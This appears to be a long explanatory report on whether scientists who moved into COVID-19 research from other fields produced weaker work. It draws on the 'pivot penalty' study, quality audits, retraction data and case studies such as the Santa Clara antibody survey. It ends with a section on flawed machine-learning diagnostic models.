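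A smaller version of the experiment adds to this doubt. It followed 843 scientists who had repeatedly cited psychology findings that later failed to replicate. Their pivot size rose by 0.014 and their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the fall by the rise, as before, implies that a full pivot lowers the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, so chance alone could explain this, but so could failed replications hurting these scientists in other ways. The retraction experiment is good evidence that being driven off a line of work lowers the impact of scientists' papers, but weaker evidence on how much of that drop comes from unfamiliarity with the new subject.

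The pandemic drew scientists towards a subject rather than pushing them away from one, and it did so everywhere at once. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that this left no unaffected group for comparison, so they could not repeat the experiment for COVID-19.

### Teams, new co-authors and funding

Outsiders could make up for missing knowledge by collaborating. COVID-19 papers had 1.5 more authors (28%) than was typical for their fields, and their authors worked with new colleagues unusually often. (Cunningham and colleagues found smaller teams, but both results can be true if the people who took up the subject usually work in large groups.) Larger teams and teams with more new co-authors had more impact. But within each kind of team, Hill and colleagues found that papers with larger pivots did worse, for COVID-19 and for other subjects.

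Hill and colleagues did not test whether bringing in a specialist helps. They defined a "new co-author" as anyone the author had not published with before, whatever their field. Two physicists writing their first paper together would count as new co-authors, but a physicist and a virologist who had already published together would not. The researchers recorded whether new co-authors came from the same main field, but they divided the papers only by the number of new co-authors.

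Part of the penalty may reflect a lack of specialists. Hill and colleagues define a paper's pivot size as the average for its authors, so adding a virologist who has stayed close to their earlier work lowers it. A paper by a physicist at 0.9 and a virologist at 0.1 scores 0.5. If five authors average 0.95, none of them can be below 0.75, so the team cannot include anyone like that virologist. The papers that did worst were therefore ones in which every author was far from their recent work. This fits Sikdar and colleagues' view that teams should include specialists, although one cannot tell from the average whether one specialist among several outsiders is enough.

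Impact fell as pivot size grew among both funded and unfunded papers, so funding did not remove the penalty either. Papers that acknowledged a grant tended to have small pivots, probably because funders pay for particular projects and expect researchers to carry them out. COVID-19 papers were less likely than others to acknowledge a grant at every pivot size. This is a little surprising given Pai's account of special calls for pandemic projects, but the money may have arrived too late to be acknowledged in papers from 2020.

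### Novelty and conventional grounding

Outsiders are supposed to bring fresh ideas, and papers with larger pivots did combine sources in more unusual ways. Hill and colleagues took every pair of journals that a paper cites and measured how often other papers cite both. A paper is novel if at least some of its pairs are rare, and conventional if its typical pair is common. Earlier research had found that the most successful papers tend to be both, with a few unusual pairs among mostly common ones. Papers with large pivots were usually novel but not conventional.

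Unusual combinations of sources explain very little of the penalty. When Hill and colleagues compared papers from 2010 that were about equally conventional, the chance of a hit still fell by about 10 percentage points as pivot size went from 0 to 1. Adjusting for novelty as well barely changed the figure.

*Pandemics are catalysts of scientific novelty* (Liu, Bu and colleagues, 2020) found that coronavirus research became more novel after the COVID-19 outbreak. It analysed 98,981 papers from before and during the pandemic, using a language model trained on biomedical texts to judge how unusual each paper's combination of genes, diseases, proteins and similar items was. Papers with more first-time collaboration were more novel, which Liu and colleagues see as a benefit of reaching out to new partners. But a worthless drug suggestion can also be a highly unusual combination of a drug and a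 disease, so research could have become better or worse as novelty rose.

### Weaker papers or unfair readers

*Nature*, which published the study, also ran an editorial about it. According to the summary in Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, the editorial treats the penalty as a problem to fix and argues that scientists should be able to work outside their specialism now and then "without a penalty to their career". This argument is strongest if useful papers are cited less because they are far from a scientist's earlier work. The lower citation counts would be accurate if distant papers were less useful.

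Papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as those with large pivots to pass the highest citation thresholds Hill and colleagues examined, from the top 10% of papers up to the top 0.1%. These data do not support the argument that exploration is worthwhile because a rare breakthrough makes up for many failures.

In *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'* (Undark, 2025), the biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu says he thinks both explanations are partly right. He thinks some suspicion of outsiders is justified, because learning a field well enough to contribute to it is hard and ought to be. But he also thinks recognition depends heavily on networks and pedigree, which scientists leave behind when they change subject. He wants universities to take the penalty into account when they hire and promote, though he doesn't think pivoting is necessarily better than staying in one field.

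In one test, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author in the same journal, and the penalty became 26% less steep. These papers passed the same editors and reach many of the same readers, so the penalty should have vanished if outsiders attract few citations only because they publish where specialists do not look. Editors also do not seem to have demanded much more of outsiders. If they had, the papers they accepted would have been unusually good, and one would expect those papers to do better than the author's other papers in that journal, not worse. Even so, readers of a large general journal may recognise an author's name on one subject and not on another.

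Preprints include papers that journals may have rejected. Of 1.07 million preprints posted between 2015 and 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published in a journal within five years. Those with the largest pivots were 35% less likely to be published, and only about two-thirds were. Studies of published papers therefore understate the penalty. If the 2.2% hit rate applied to the preprints with the largest pivots, counting the unpublished ones would lower it to about 1.5%. (The study's supplement describes this adjustment as a fall of two-thirds, but its own formula gives one-third.) However, reviewers could be as prejudiced as readers, so the result does not show which explanation is right.

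Evidence from outside universities is more helpful, because inventors and investors have less reason to care about a scientist's academic standing. Patents were less likely to cite papers with large pivots. Papers with very small pivots also had few citations from patents, but that mostly disappeared once Hill and colleagues allowed for differences between fields. They also measured pivots for patents themselves, and found that patents further from their inventors' earlier work were worth less to the companies that owned them, based on share-price movements on the day a patent was granted. Corporate inventors are a different group from academics who took up COVID-19, but this measure of value doesn't depend on citations, which makes it hard to believe that citation habits explain the entire penalty.

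These tests suggest that papers far from a scientist's earlier work are somewhat less useful on average, and that reputation adds to the penalty in impact. They don't show how much each factor contributes, and they provide little evidence about accuracy.

The published criticism is fairly mild. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Kao and Reinstein (2025) summarise a review of the preprint organised by the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. The evaluator praised the data but thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. Other concerns were that distant work might be recognised later, that journals' preferences change, and that fields might be a better basis for measuring distance than journals. Hill and colleagues address two of these in the supplement to the published study. The penalty was similar whether they counted citations over two, five or ten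 years, and it remained when they measured distance by field. The neglected benefits are a more serious gap. If an outsider's mediocre paper alerts specialists to a useful method, the specialists' later papers may receive most of the credit.

### Whether outsiders catch up

Hill and colleagues did not track whether outsiders' later papers on a new subject improved. Their measure would make this hard to see, because it compares each paper with the author's previous three years of work. In the example above, the author's first paper in a new area had a pivot size of 0.80. If the next paper cites exactly the same journals, its pivot size is only about 0.26, because the first paper now counts as past work. The author looks like much less of an outsider after one paper, even if they have learned little. A direct test would compare the impact of outsiders' first, second and tenth papers on a subject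 with that of specialists' papers from the same months. No follow-up study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for COVID-19.

The nearest evidence concerns people who change field before they become researchers. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 38.5% were for a different subject from the applicant's last degree. An applicant making an average-sized move had a 5.3% lower chance of admission than one with similar grades who stayed in the same field. Students who changed field also took longer to graduate, but they published as many early papers as other students, and those papers were cited as widely.

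This could mean that several years of training can make up for a late start, or that admissions committees let in only the most promising switchers. In either case, a doctoral student has years of courses and supervision by specialists, whereas an outsider to COVID-19 research in April 2020 often had a few weeks and no supervisor. Xiang and colleagues also found signs that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field reduced the disadvantage in admissions by about three-quarters, but by their main measure of distance this could have been due to chance.

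Studies of whole careers disagree on whether changing direction raises citation impact. *Become a better you* (2021) reports that the more scientists changed direction between early and late career, the more their citation impact rose. This can be true alongside the pivot penalty, because a first paper in a new field may do badly even if a permanent move raises citations later, especially if the new field is fashionable and everyone's papers there attract more citations, a possibility the study raises. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018), which used the subject codes of physics papers, reports that scientists who often switched topics had fewer citations per paper. Moving once and staying may therefore affect citations differently from moving repeatedly. Most outsiders who wrote one or two papers on COVID-19 and then returned to their own subject did not stay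 long enough to benefit from the move.

Distance can even be an advantage when a field changes so quickly that experience in it loses value. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning after 2012. Those who stayed closest to their earlier work published more papers but had less citation impact, and impact per author kept rising as people moved further away. Bao and colleagues argue that the new methods devalued the expertise behind established researchers' earlier success. Most of these people were moving within machine learning, so they were hardly outsiders.

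Existing knowledge in virology and epidemiology mostly remained useful during the COVID-19 pandemic. The disease was new, but researchers relied on earlier coronavirus work to develop vaccines, and standard epidemic models still applied. When outsiders entered these fields in 2020, that knowledge had generally become more valuable.

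## Quality audits and retractions of COVID-19 papers

Audits and retractions are better evidence of how many outsiders' papers were wrong than citations and journal rankings, which reflect how readers and editors received the papers. Three teams graded COVID-19 papers from the first months of the pandemic against standard checklists, and all three found them clearly weaker than papers on other subjects from the same journals. None of the teams recorded what the authors had worked on before, so the audits don't show whether outsiders' papers were worse than those by researchers in the field.

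### Three audits of early clinical papers

*Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications* (Zdravkovic, Berger-Estilita and colleagues, 2020) compared 13 original articles on COVID-19 with 52 on other subjects, all published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* or *The Lancet* between 12 March and 12 April 2020. Two reviewers scored each article on 14 items covering its question, design, protection against bias and reporting, with up to two points per item. The COVID-19 articles averaged 12.6 points out of 28, and the others averaged 23.7.

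The largest audit is by Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*. They found 686 clinical studies of COVID-19 published by 14 May 2020. For 539 of these, they could find a partner: a study of the same design that the same journal had published about a year earlier. Most were case series, which describe a group of patients without comparing them with anyone else. Cohort studies follow groups of people over time, and case–control studies compare people who have a condition with people who don't. Each design has its own checklist:

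| Design and measure | COVID-19 papers | Papers from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Case series (277 pairs), average score out of 5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cohort studies (174 pairs), average score out of 8 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Case–control studies (32 pairs), average score out of 8 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Diagnostic studies (53 pairs), share with low risk of bias | 23% | 45% |

The article's figures for diagnostic studies are doubtful because it counts 12 low-risk papers among the 53 matched COVID-19 studies but only four among all 63.

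This is the only one of the three audits that measured how long journals took to accept papers. The median was 13 days for the COVID-19 papers and 110 days for the others.

Quinn, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Following the science?*, compared COVID-19 papers with others published in the same three journals and the *British Medical Journal* between February and mid-May 2020, without matching them one to one. Pairs of reviewers judged each paper's risk of bias with a tool suited to its design, and rated 33% of the 54 COVID-19 papers as low risk, compared with 73% of roughly 110 others. After adjustment for design, journal, publication date, funding and whether the result was positive, the odds of a low-risk rating were still about six times as high for papers on other subjects, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2 to 18).

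The three results are not fully independent. Quinn's audit covers all the journals and dates in Zdravkovic's, so many of the same COVID-19 articles probably counted in both. Reviewers also knew which papers were about COVID-19, and Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that they may have marked those papers down. The gaps are still large, though, and appear with different checklists and comparison groups.

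### How much of the gap comes from early-stage research

Some of the gap exists because certain kinds of research were impossible in March 2020. Zdravkovic's headline scores show this most clearly. Items that reviewers marked "not applicable", such as concealing the treatment from patients in a purely descriptive study, added nothing to the total out of 28. Nearly every item applies to randomised trials, which made up 38 of the 52 articles on other subjects. Only one of the 13 COVID-19 articles was a trial.

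Zdravkovic and colleagues also calculated each article's score as a percentage of the points available to it, which is a much fairer comparison. The COVID-19 articles still scored lower, averaging 72% against 91% for the others, but the gap was proportionally far smaller than the one between the raw scores of 12.6 and 23.7.

Jung and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing studies of the same design. But even here, the item with the biggest gap was whether patients had been followed for long enough. Among case series, 57% of COVID-19 papers passed, compared with 97% of the earlier papers. Based on the published item scores, this item accounts for about 40% of the total gap for case series and about 30% for cohort studies. Patients could not have been followed for a year when the disease had existed for only four months. Researchers could have waited to publish, but publishing early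 does not show that they didn't know how to run a study.

Other differences are harder to excuse. Only 63% of COVID-19 case–control studies properly defined their control groups, compared with 91% of the earlier studies. Excluding case series, 1.5% of COVID-19 studies calculated in advance how many patients they needed, compared with 11.5% of the earlier ones.

Study design explains little of the gap in risk of bias that Quinn and colleagues found between COVID-19 papers and other papers. Among observational studies, 32% of COVID-19 papers had a low risk of bias, compared with 61% of other papers. Among trials, one in six COVID-19 papers had a low risk of bias, compared with 46 in 60 other papers. Quinn and colleagues also checked how completely papers reported what the researchers had done. COVID-19 papers included 72% of the recommended details and other papers 84%, but among papers with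 the same study design the difference was only three to six percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Haste is an obvious explanation for the rest. Jung and colleagues report that papers accepted in under 13 days were less likely to get a high score (34%) than papers that took longer (46%). But these figures seem to include older papers, because they cover 256 cohort studies and the whole audit contains only 199 on COVID-19. If so, the difference may largely reflect the finding that COVID-19 papers were accepted faster and scored lower than older ones. Comparing COVID-19 papers only with each other would give better evidence about haste.

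### What matching controls for

Medical journals vary widely in how strict they are. If weak journals had published more COVID-19 papers than strong ones, the average COVID-19 paper would look bad even if every journal had kept its standards. Matching on journal rules this out, because it compares each COVID-19 paper only with a paper from the same journal.

Matching COVID-19 papers with earlier papers from the same journal does not rule out a change in the editors' behaviour. Horbach's sample of review reports suggests that editors may have asked less of a COVID-19 paper than of a paper on asthma. Matching also does not make the authors alike. In Jung's audit, 70% of the matched COVID-19 papers came from Asia or Oceania, compared with 31% of the earlier papers.

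Matching papers by journal could hide some of the harm outsiders did. Hill and colleagues found that scientists working far from their earlier research tended to publish in less successful journals. Comparing papers only within a journal removes that part of the difference between outsiders and specialists.

Zdravkovic's team counted each paper's authors, including 38 on a report of two patients. Jung's team recorded the region where authors worked and Quinn's recorded who had funded them, but none of the three teams recorded the authors' fields.

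The audits mainly covered case series, which require patients, so most of the authors were presumably doctors at hospitals that treated COVID-19. Some were probably surgeons or dermatologists describing a disease they would not normally treat, while physicists and engineers were probably rare. If so, quality fell substantially in papers that scientists from the most distant fields could seldom write, and haste, thin data and lenient review are enough to explain much of the fall. This explanation does not necessarily apply to mathematical and computer models, which outsiders could build from public data. The audits included few of these, and risk-of-bias reviews found widespread faults in prediction models too.

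Some plainly expert work also received low grades. Kathy Leung and her colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, one of the leading centres for infectious disease epidemiology, studied China's first wave. Zdravkovic and colleagues classed their study as low-grade evidence because it is a modelling study, but thought its findings should influence public health policy. Another of the 13 articles, an early description of hospital patients in Wuhan, had missing data and a small sample, but 33 sets of clinical guidelines used it. Doctors who had never seen the disease needed such a description, even an imperfect one.

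Early COVID-19 findings were useful but risky to rely on, because readers could not tell which would hold up. In *Is rapid scientific publication also high quality?*, Khatter, Naughton and colleagues found that the most widely shared early COVID-19 papers were mostly low-quality case series.

### How often journals retracted COVID-19 papers

Early reports of an alarming retraction rate relied on a small number of papers. Yeo-Teh and Tang put the rate at 9.7 per 10,000 COVID-19 papers in June 2020. In *COVID-19 article retractions in journals indexed in PubMed*, Peterson, Alexander and Nugent (2022) repeated the search in August 2021 and found 43 retractions among 154,562 papers, or 2.8 per 10,000. They compare this with a rate of about 4 per 10,000 across science. The rate for H1N1 influenza was also about 4 per 10,000, but that figure is based on two retractions in the first 19 months of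 the outbreak.

The retraction rate had fallen because papers were appearing much faster than journals could investigate them. Retractions then began to catch up. *Retractions of COVID-19-Related Research Publications During and After the Pandemic* (Mattoon, Casadevall and Fang, 2025) found 244 retracted COVID-19 papers in PubMed. In 2023, Furuse had found only 40 there, among papers published up to the end of 2022. Different search terms probably explain some of this sixfold gap, but it is still large enough to make Furuse's low retraction rate for COVID-19 unsafe to rely on.

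Retraction Watch keeps the longest list of retracted COVID-19 papers, which had more than 460 entries in January 2026, up from over 375 at the end of 2023 (Retraction Watch, 2026). Dividing 460 by the 718,660 COVID-19 publications that Ioannidis and colleagues counted in Scopus gives a rough rate of 6.4 per 10,000. The list includes withdrawn preprints, which raises the rate, and probably misses some papers that publishers retracted in bulk, which lowers it. For comparison, journals had retracted 6.0 per 10,000 of all the papers in PubMed from 1999 to 2022, according to Furuse.

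About six retractions per 10,000 papers is probably the best available estimate for COVID-19 research, and it is close to the normal rate. What this implies about quality depends on how closely people checked the papers. If critics were twice as likely to catch a serious flaw in a COVID-19 paper as in another paper, equal retraction rates would mean that such flaws were half as common in COVID-19 research.

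There are signs that COVID-19 papers received closer scrutiny, but nobody has used them to correct the retraction rates. Bakker, Reardon and colleagues found in *Consistency and Completeness of Retractions in Public Health Research on COVID-19* that public health papers on COVID-19 were retracted after a median of 120 days, compared with 326 days for those on other subjects. However, the comparison group goes back to 1978, so its older papers could be retracted decades after publication. The number of retracted COVID-19 papers is still rising, by about 40 a year since 2023, so the final retraction rate will be somewhat higher than today's.

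Some of these retractions were unrelated to whether the authors knew the subject. Mattoon and colleagues attribute 18% of the retractions to manipulated peer review and 21% to error. More than half resulted from problems that journals could have noticed before publication, such as plagiarism, missing ethics approval or a compromised review.

In the four leading journals that Quinn and colleagues audited, seven of the 54 COVID-19 papers (13%) had a retraction or major correction, and none of the other papers did. The 13% rate is far above six per 10,000, partly because it includes corrections and partly because thousands of readers examined those papers within days. With that much scrutiny, a high rate may mean that criticism was getting errors corrected.

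### The authors of retracted papers

*Comparison of the Characteristics of COVID-19 and Non–COVID-19 Retractions*, presented at the 2022 Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, comes closest to connecting retractions with the researchers who wrote the papers. Shi, Abritis and colleagues compared 140 retracted COVID-19 studies with 397 retracted medical studies on other subjects, all from Retraction Watch's database, excluding those produced by paper mills. They looked up each study's first and last authors. In medicine, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author usually leads the group.

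The COVID-19 authors were the more accomplished. Shi and colleagues measured this with the h-index, which is the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 50, 20, 9, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, since four of the papers have at least four citations. Shi, Abritis and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Retracted Research Articles About COVID-19 vs Other Topics*, the later published version with 138 and 380 studies, gives these medians:

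| Authors of retracted studies | COVID-19 | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| First author's h-index | 7 | 2 |
| Last author's h-index | 17 | 5 |
| Years since first author's first publication | 9 | 4 |
| Years since last author's first publication | 16 | 10 |

A typical retracted COVID-19 paper had a first author who had been publishing for nine years and a last author who had been publishing for sixteen. This is evidence against the idea that beginners were responsible for the failures of COVID-19 research.

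A high h-index shows experience in research, but not necessarily in the subject. Linus Pauling, for example, would have had a very high h-index when he started writing about vitamin C. The measure doesn't distinguish established outsiders from established specialists, so the result doesn't show whether these authors were working in their own field.

The comparison also lacks a group of unretracted COVID-19 papers. Scientists whose COVID-19 papers were retracted may just resemble other COVID-19 researchers, who were an accomplished group by Hill and colleagues' measures. Citation habits also vary between countries and fields, and 62% of the other retracted papers had a first author working in Asia, compared with 41% of the retracted COVID-19 papers.

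Shi and colleagues recorded authors' degrees, the closest any of these studies came to examining authors' backgrounds. Among first authors whose training was known, 32% of those on COVID-19 papers had a PhD and no medical degree, compared with 19% on other subjects. This might reflect more non-physicians writing about a disease, or equally, more virologists and epidemiologists, many of whom have PhDs. The difference was small among last authors (32% and 27%), and the training of a third of first authors in the comparison group was unknown.

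The type of study is more suggestive. In the conference version, models made up 13.6% of retracted COVID-19 studies and 1.8% of other retracted studies. Anyone with a computer and public case counts could build an epidemic model, so one would expect distant outsiders to make mistakes here. However, models were a much larger part of COVID-19 research than of medicine in general. If they made up about 13% of all COVID-19 studies, journals retracted them about as often as other COVID-19 studies. Shi and colleagues do not report that share, or who wrote the 18 retracted models in their published version.

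Of the COVID-19 retractions, 61% were unexplained or involved a concern other than misconduct, compared with 33% of retractions on other subjects. Even after looking up every author's field, a researcher would often be unable to tell whether ignorance of the subject had caused the problem.

### Walach, Klement and Aukema on vaccine deaths

In June 2021 the journal *Vaccines* published *The Safety of COVID-19 Vaccinations—We Should Rethink the Policy*, by Harald Walach, Rainer Klement and Wouter Aukema. The paper was later retracted. Walach is a clinical psychologist and historian of science, Klement a physicist at a German hospital who had studied diets for cancer patients, and Aukema an independent data analyst. The journalist Meredith Wadman reported in *Science* that none of them had trained in vaccinology, virology or epidemiology.

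The authors estimated from an Israeli study of the Pfizer vaccine that 16,000 people had to be vaccinated to prevent one death from COVID-19, or about 6 deaths prevented per 100,000 people. They compared this with about 4 reports of death per 100,000 vaccinations in the Dutch register of suspected side effects, and concluded that vaccination caused two deaths for every three it prevented.

The second number counts deaths reported after vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused them. Doctors and members of the public report events that follow a vaccination so that investigators can look for unusual patterns. Very old people were among the first groups the Netherlands vaccinated, soon after health-care workers. In a group of 100,000 people so old that one in ten dies each year, about 190 will die in any given week, with or without a vaccine, and some of those deaths will end up in the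 register.

The first number also made vaccination look worse than it was. The Israeli study followed people for only a few weeks, when most had little chance of dying from COVID-19, but the vaccine's protection lasted longer. The authors therefore counted only part of the benefit while treating every reported death as harm.

Both mistakes came from misunderstanding what the data recorded, not from faulty arithmetic. Ballantyne warns of this problem when people apply their skills in another field without knowing its evidence. Peer review did not supply the missing knowledge. One of the three reviewers, a chemist, had found no methodological flaws. Ioannidis's team feared that papers would be reviewed by people no closer to the subject than the authors, and this is at least one instance.

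Several vaccine researchers resigned from the editorial board of *Vaccines* in protest, and the Dutch register objected to the use of its data. The journal retracted the paper eight days after publishing it, on the grounds that the authors had presented the reports as deaths caused by vaccination. The authors replied that they had not misused the data and had acknowledged its weaknesses. They republished the article elsewhere that August. The same summer, *JAMA Pediatrics* published a second paper by Walach, on carbon dioxide levels in children wearing masks, and retracted it within weeks. Another journal published a new version in 2022. Mattoon and colleagues found that retracted COVID-19 papers on controversial subjects continued to receive media attention, so a quick retraction may have limited effect.

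### The Santa Clara antibody survey

The Santa Clara survey came from researchers with far better credentials for their subject. Eran Bendavid, an infectious-disease physician at Stanford, led it. His co-authors included Jay Bhattacharya, a physician and health economist, and Ioannidis, who later severely criticized outsiders.

In early April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, a sign of past infection. They recruited most of them through Facebook advertisements. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive. After adjusting for the test's accuracy and for differences between the volunteers and the county's population, they estimated in a preprint that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. That was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, which implied that the virus killed a far smaller share of the people it infected than most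 experts feared.

Statisticians quickly pointed out that false positives could account for much of this. The team had data on 401 blood samples known to contain no antibodies, two of which had tested positive. That suggests a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which would produce about 17 false positives among 3,330 people. But because this estimate is based on only two errors, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 1.7%, which would produce about 57 false positives, more than all the positive results in the survey.

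Critics also worried that people who had been ill would be more eager to volunteer for a test. Reweighting the sample to match the county had also raised the estimate from 1.5% to 2.8%, before the correction for test accuracy. Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University, wrote that the authors owed the public an apology.

Bendavid and his colleagues posted a revised version within two weeks. They had collected results for 3,324 samples without antibodies, 16 of which had tested positive. The estimated false-positive rate was still 0.5%, but its plausible upper limit was now about 0.8%, or 27 of the people tested, so false positives alone could no longer explain the result. They addressed the recruitment problem less fully, noting that volunteers might be unusually healthy as well as unusually likely to have been ill. The peer-reviewed version, published in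 2021 in the *International Journal of Epidemiology*, gives an infected share of 2.8% (range 1.3% to 4.2%) with reweighting and 1.2% without it.

Gelman and his colleague Bob Carpenter were not satisfied, because the 3,324 samples came from 13 separate sets and the test's accuracy might have differed between them. If it did, pooling the sets makes the estimate look more certain than it is. They concluded that the data were compatible with the original claim but also with hardly any infections.

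A survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, using leftover blood samples from late April, found antibodies in about 1% of people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Across the survey's ten sites, infections were 6 to 24 times as numerous as reported cases. The Stanford team was right that official counts missed most infections, but its first estimate was probably too high and was certainly stated with too much confidence.

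Gelman, the best-known person to identify the statistical error, came from outside epidemiology. He did not need to know much about coronaviruses to see that two false positives in 401 samples were too few to support the claim. His statistical skills carried over to epidemiology, which Ballantyne accepts can sometimes happen.

### Other errors by specialists

Specialists also produced the study that did most to promote hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Didier Raoult, who directed a large infectious-disease institute in Marseille, was among the most cited microbiologists. In March 2020 his group reported that the drug cleared the virus faster in 20 treated patients than in 16 untreated ones. The group had not assigned patients at random, and it left six other treated patients out of the analysis, including one who died and three who went into intensive care.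 The journal accepted the paper within about a day and retracted it in December 2024.

By the end of June 2020, researchers had registered 230 trials of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, according to Jung and colleagues. Large randomised trials found no benefit. The hydroxychloroquine effort probably used more patients and money than most mistakes by scientists from distant fields.

In January 2020, specialists in tropical medicine and virology in Germany reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a traveller from Shanghai had passed on the virus while she had no symptoms. They had not spoken to her before publishing, and it later emerged that she had felt ill. Their report was wrong about her case, but later research confirmed that people can spread the virus before they notice symptoms.

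In June 2020, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* each retracted a large study of hospital records because nobody could verify that the data were genuine. A prominent Harvard cardiologist was lead author on both, and one was about heart disease, but his expertise did not help because he had not seen the raw data. Zdravkovic's and Quinn's teams both admit that their checklists could not have caught the problem, since a reviewer can grade only what a paper reports.

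### Why famous cases cannot give an error rate

People can cite Walach to argue that outsiders are dangerous or Raoult to argue the opposite, and adding more cases to either list would not settle the matter. In Sikdar and colleagues' count, 61% of all COVID-19 works had no outbreak scientist among their authors. If someone collected 100 notorious COVID-19 papers and found that 60 had none, that would be almost exactly the number expected if having an outbreak scientist made no difference.

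Notorious papers are also an unrepresentative sample. The vaccine paper attracted critics because opponents of vaccination could use it, and the Santa Clara survey because it bore on whether to end lockdowns. A faulty model in an obscure journal may have had no readers, whether a materials scientist or an epidemiologist wrote it. Specialists' errors may be overrepresented among notorious papers, since people are more likely to act on a claim by a well-known microbiologist.

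Calculating an error rate requires data on papers that did not fail as well as those that did. Researchers could match each of the roughly 460 papers on Retraction Watch's list with several unretracted COVID-19 papers of the same type and month, then compare how far each paper was from its authors' earlier work. The necessary publication databases exist, and researchers could use Hill and colleagues' pivot measure to calculate the distances. No such study appears to have been published.

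## Machine-learning models for diagnosing COVID-19

In 2020, machine-learning researchers published hundreds of papers on programs meant to detect COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans (three-dimensional images built from many X-rays). Such papers were easy for people from outside medicine to write, and reviewers have since examined them closely.

Using machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays was a reasonable idea. The standard test, PCR, looks for the virus's genetic material in a swab, but some hospitals had too few tests, and the test missed some infected people. Chest X-rays are cheap and quick, but it takes an experienced radiologist to recognise COVID-19 in them reliably. Researchers could download neural networks already trained to sort everyday photographs and retrain them on downloaded collections of X-rays, so they needed no laboratory or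 patients of their own.

When reviewers checked how researchers had built and tested machine-learning programs for diagnosing COVID-19, they found almost none that a hospital could safely use. Early results had looked excellent. *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19* (2020), a rapid review, reports that a program called COVNet recognised 90% of CT scans from COVID-19 patients and correctly ruled out the disease in 96% of the others. It also reports that PCR detects only 71–80% of infected people.

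### The reviews by Roberts and Wynants

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers and preprints from January to early October 2020. Their search returned 2,212 items, of which 415 looked relevant from the title and abstract. They kept 319 after reading these in full, then excluded every paper that did not describe its methods well enough to be repeated. According to the University of Cambridge, where most of the team worked, this left 62 papers in the version published in a journal in 2021. None of the 62 described a model fit for clinical use.

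The university's announcement goes a little too far in applying this verdict to all of the "more than 300" models. Roberts and colleagues excluded four-fifths of the 319 papers for poor documentation. Most of the excluded papers used deep learning, and 61% of those did not properly explain how the researchers had chosen their final model. The team says that excluding a paper was not a judgement on its quality, and that the excluded papers include several good ones published in leading journals. A hospital could hardly adopt a model that nobody can reproduce, but some of the excluded models may have worked.

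The preprint covers 61 of the papers. Forty-seven teams had tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported external validation, meaning a test on data from a different source, but one of those teams had unknowingly tested its model on images used to train it.

The other large review covers models that use any kind of patient data, including age, symptoms and blood tests. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues first published *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* in April 2020 and updated it four times. The final update, from 2022, lists 731 models or validations of models from 412 studies. It appraises only the 606 that predict who will become infected or seriously ill, because diagnostic tests had become widely available after the summer of 2020. The reviewers judged 545 of these (90%) to be at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear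 risk and 29 (5%) at low risk.

The most recent assessment of diagnostic models is in the previous update, which covers papers found by July 2020. Wynants and colleagues appraised 232 models, including 75 that diagnosed COVID-19 from images or, in a few cases, from recordings of sounds such as coughs. They rated 226 (97%) at high risk of bias and none at low risk.

Both teams of reviewers used a tool called PROBAST to assess each study's patients, the information used to make predictions, the outcome and the statistical analysis. The tool is strict enough that one large and generally well-made model missed a rating of low risk of bias because a single point about its analysis was unclear.

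The final update names eight promising models. Four, known as QCovid, estimate the risk that a member of the British public will be admitted to hospital or die with COVID-19. The PRIEST score is for emergency departments, and the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model, Carr's model and Xie's model are for patients already in hospital. None of the eight diagnoses COVID-19 from an image. Several rely on measurements that hospitals already take, and two extend an existing score for spotting patients who are getting worse.

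Jehi and colleagues' model, the only diagnostic model that reviewers called promising in the previous update, used logistic regression, a much older method than deep learning. Its C index was 0.84 when its developers tested it on 2,295 people from other centres. The C index, also called the AUC when the outcome is yes or no, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The reviewers trusted this model more than some of the imaging models with reported values above 0.99.

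### How a model could score well without recognising COVID-19

Researchers usually train a model on some of their images and test it on the rest. The test is reliable only if the test images were not used in training and resemble those the model will be used on in hospitals. Many COVID-19 papers failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

To train a program to recognize COVID-19 on X-rays, researchers also need X-rays of people without the disease. For these, 16 of the 61 papers that Roberts and colleagues examined used a public collection of pneumonia X-rays in which every patient was between one and five years old. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a program could get nearly every answer right by telling adults from small children, which would be useless on a ward full of adults. Researchers who used the collection often didn't mention the patients' ages. Many also misnamed it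 after a copy on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, which suggests that they had not gone back to the original publication.

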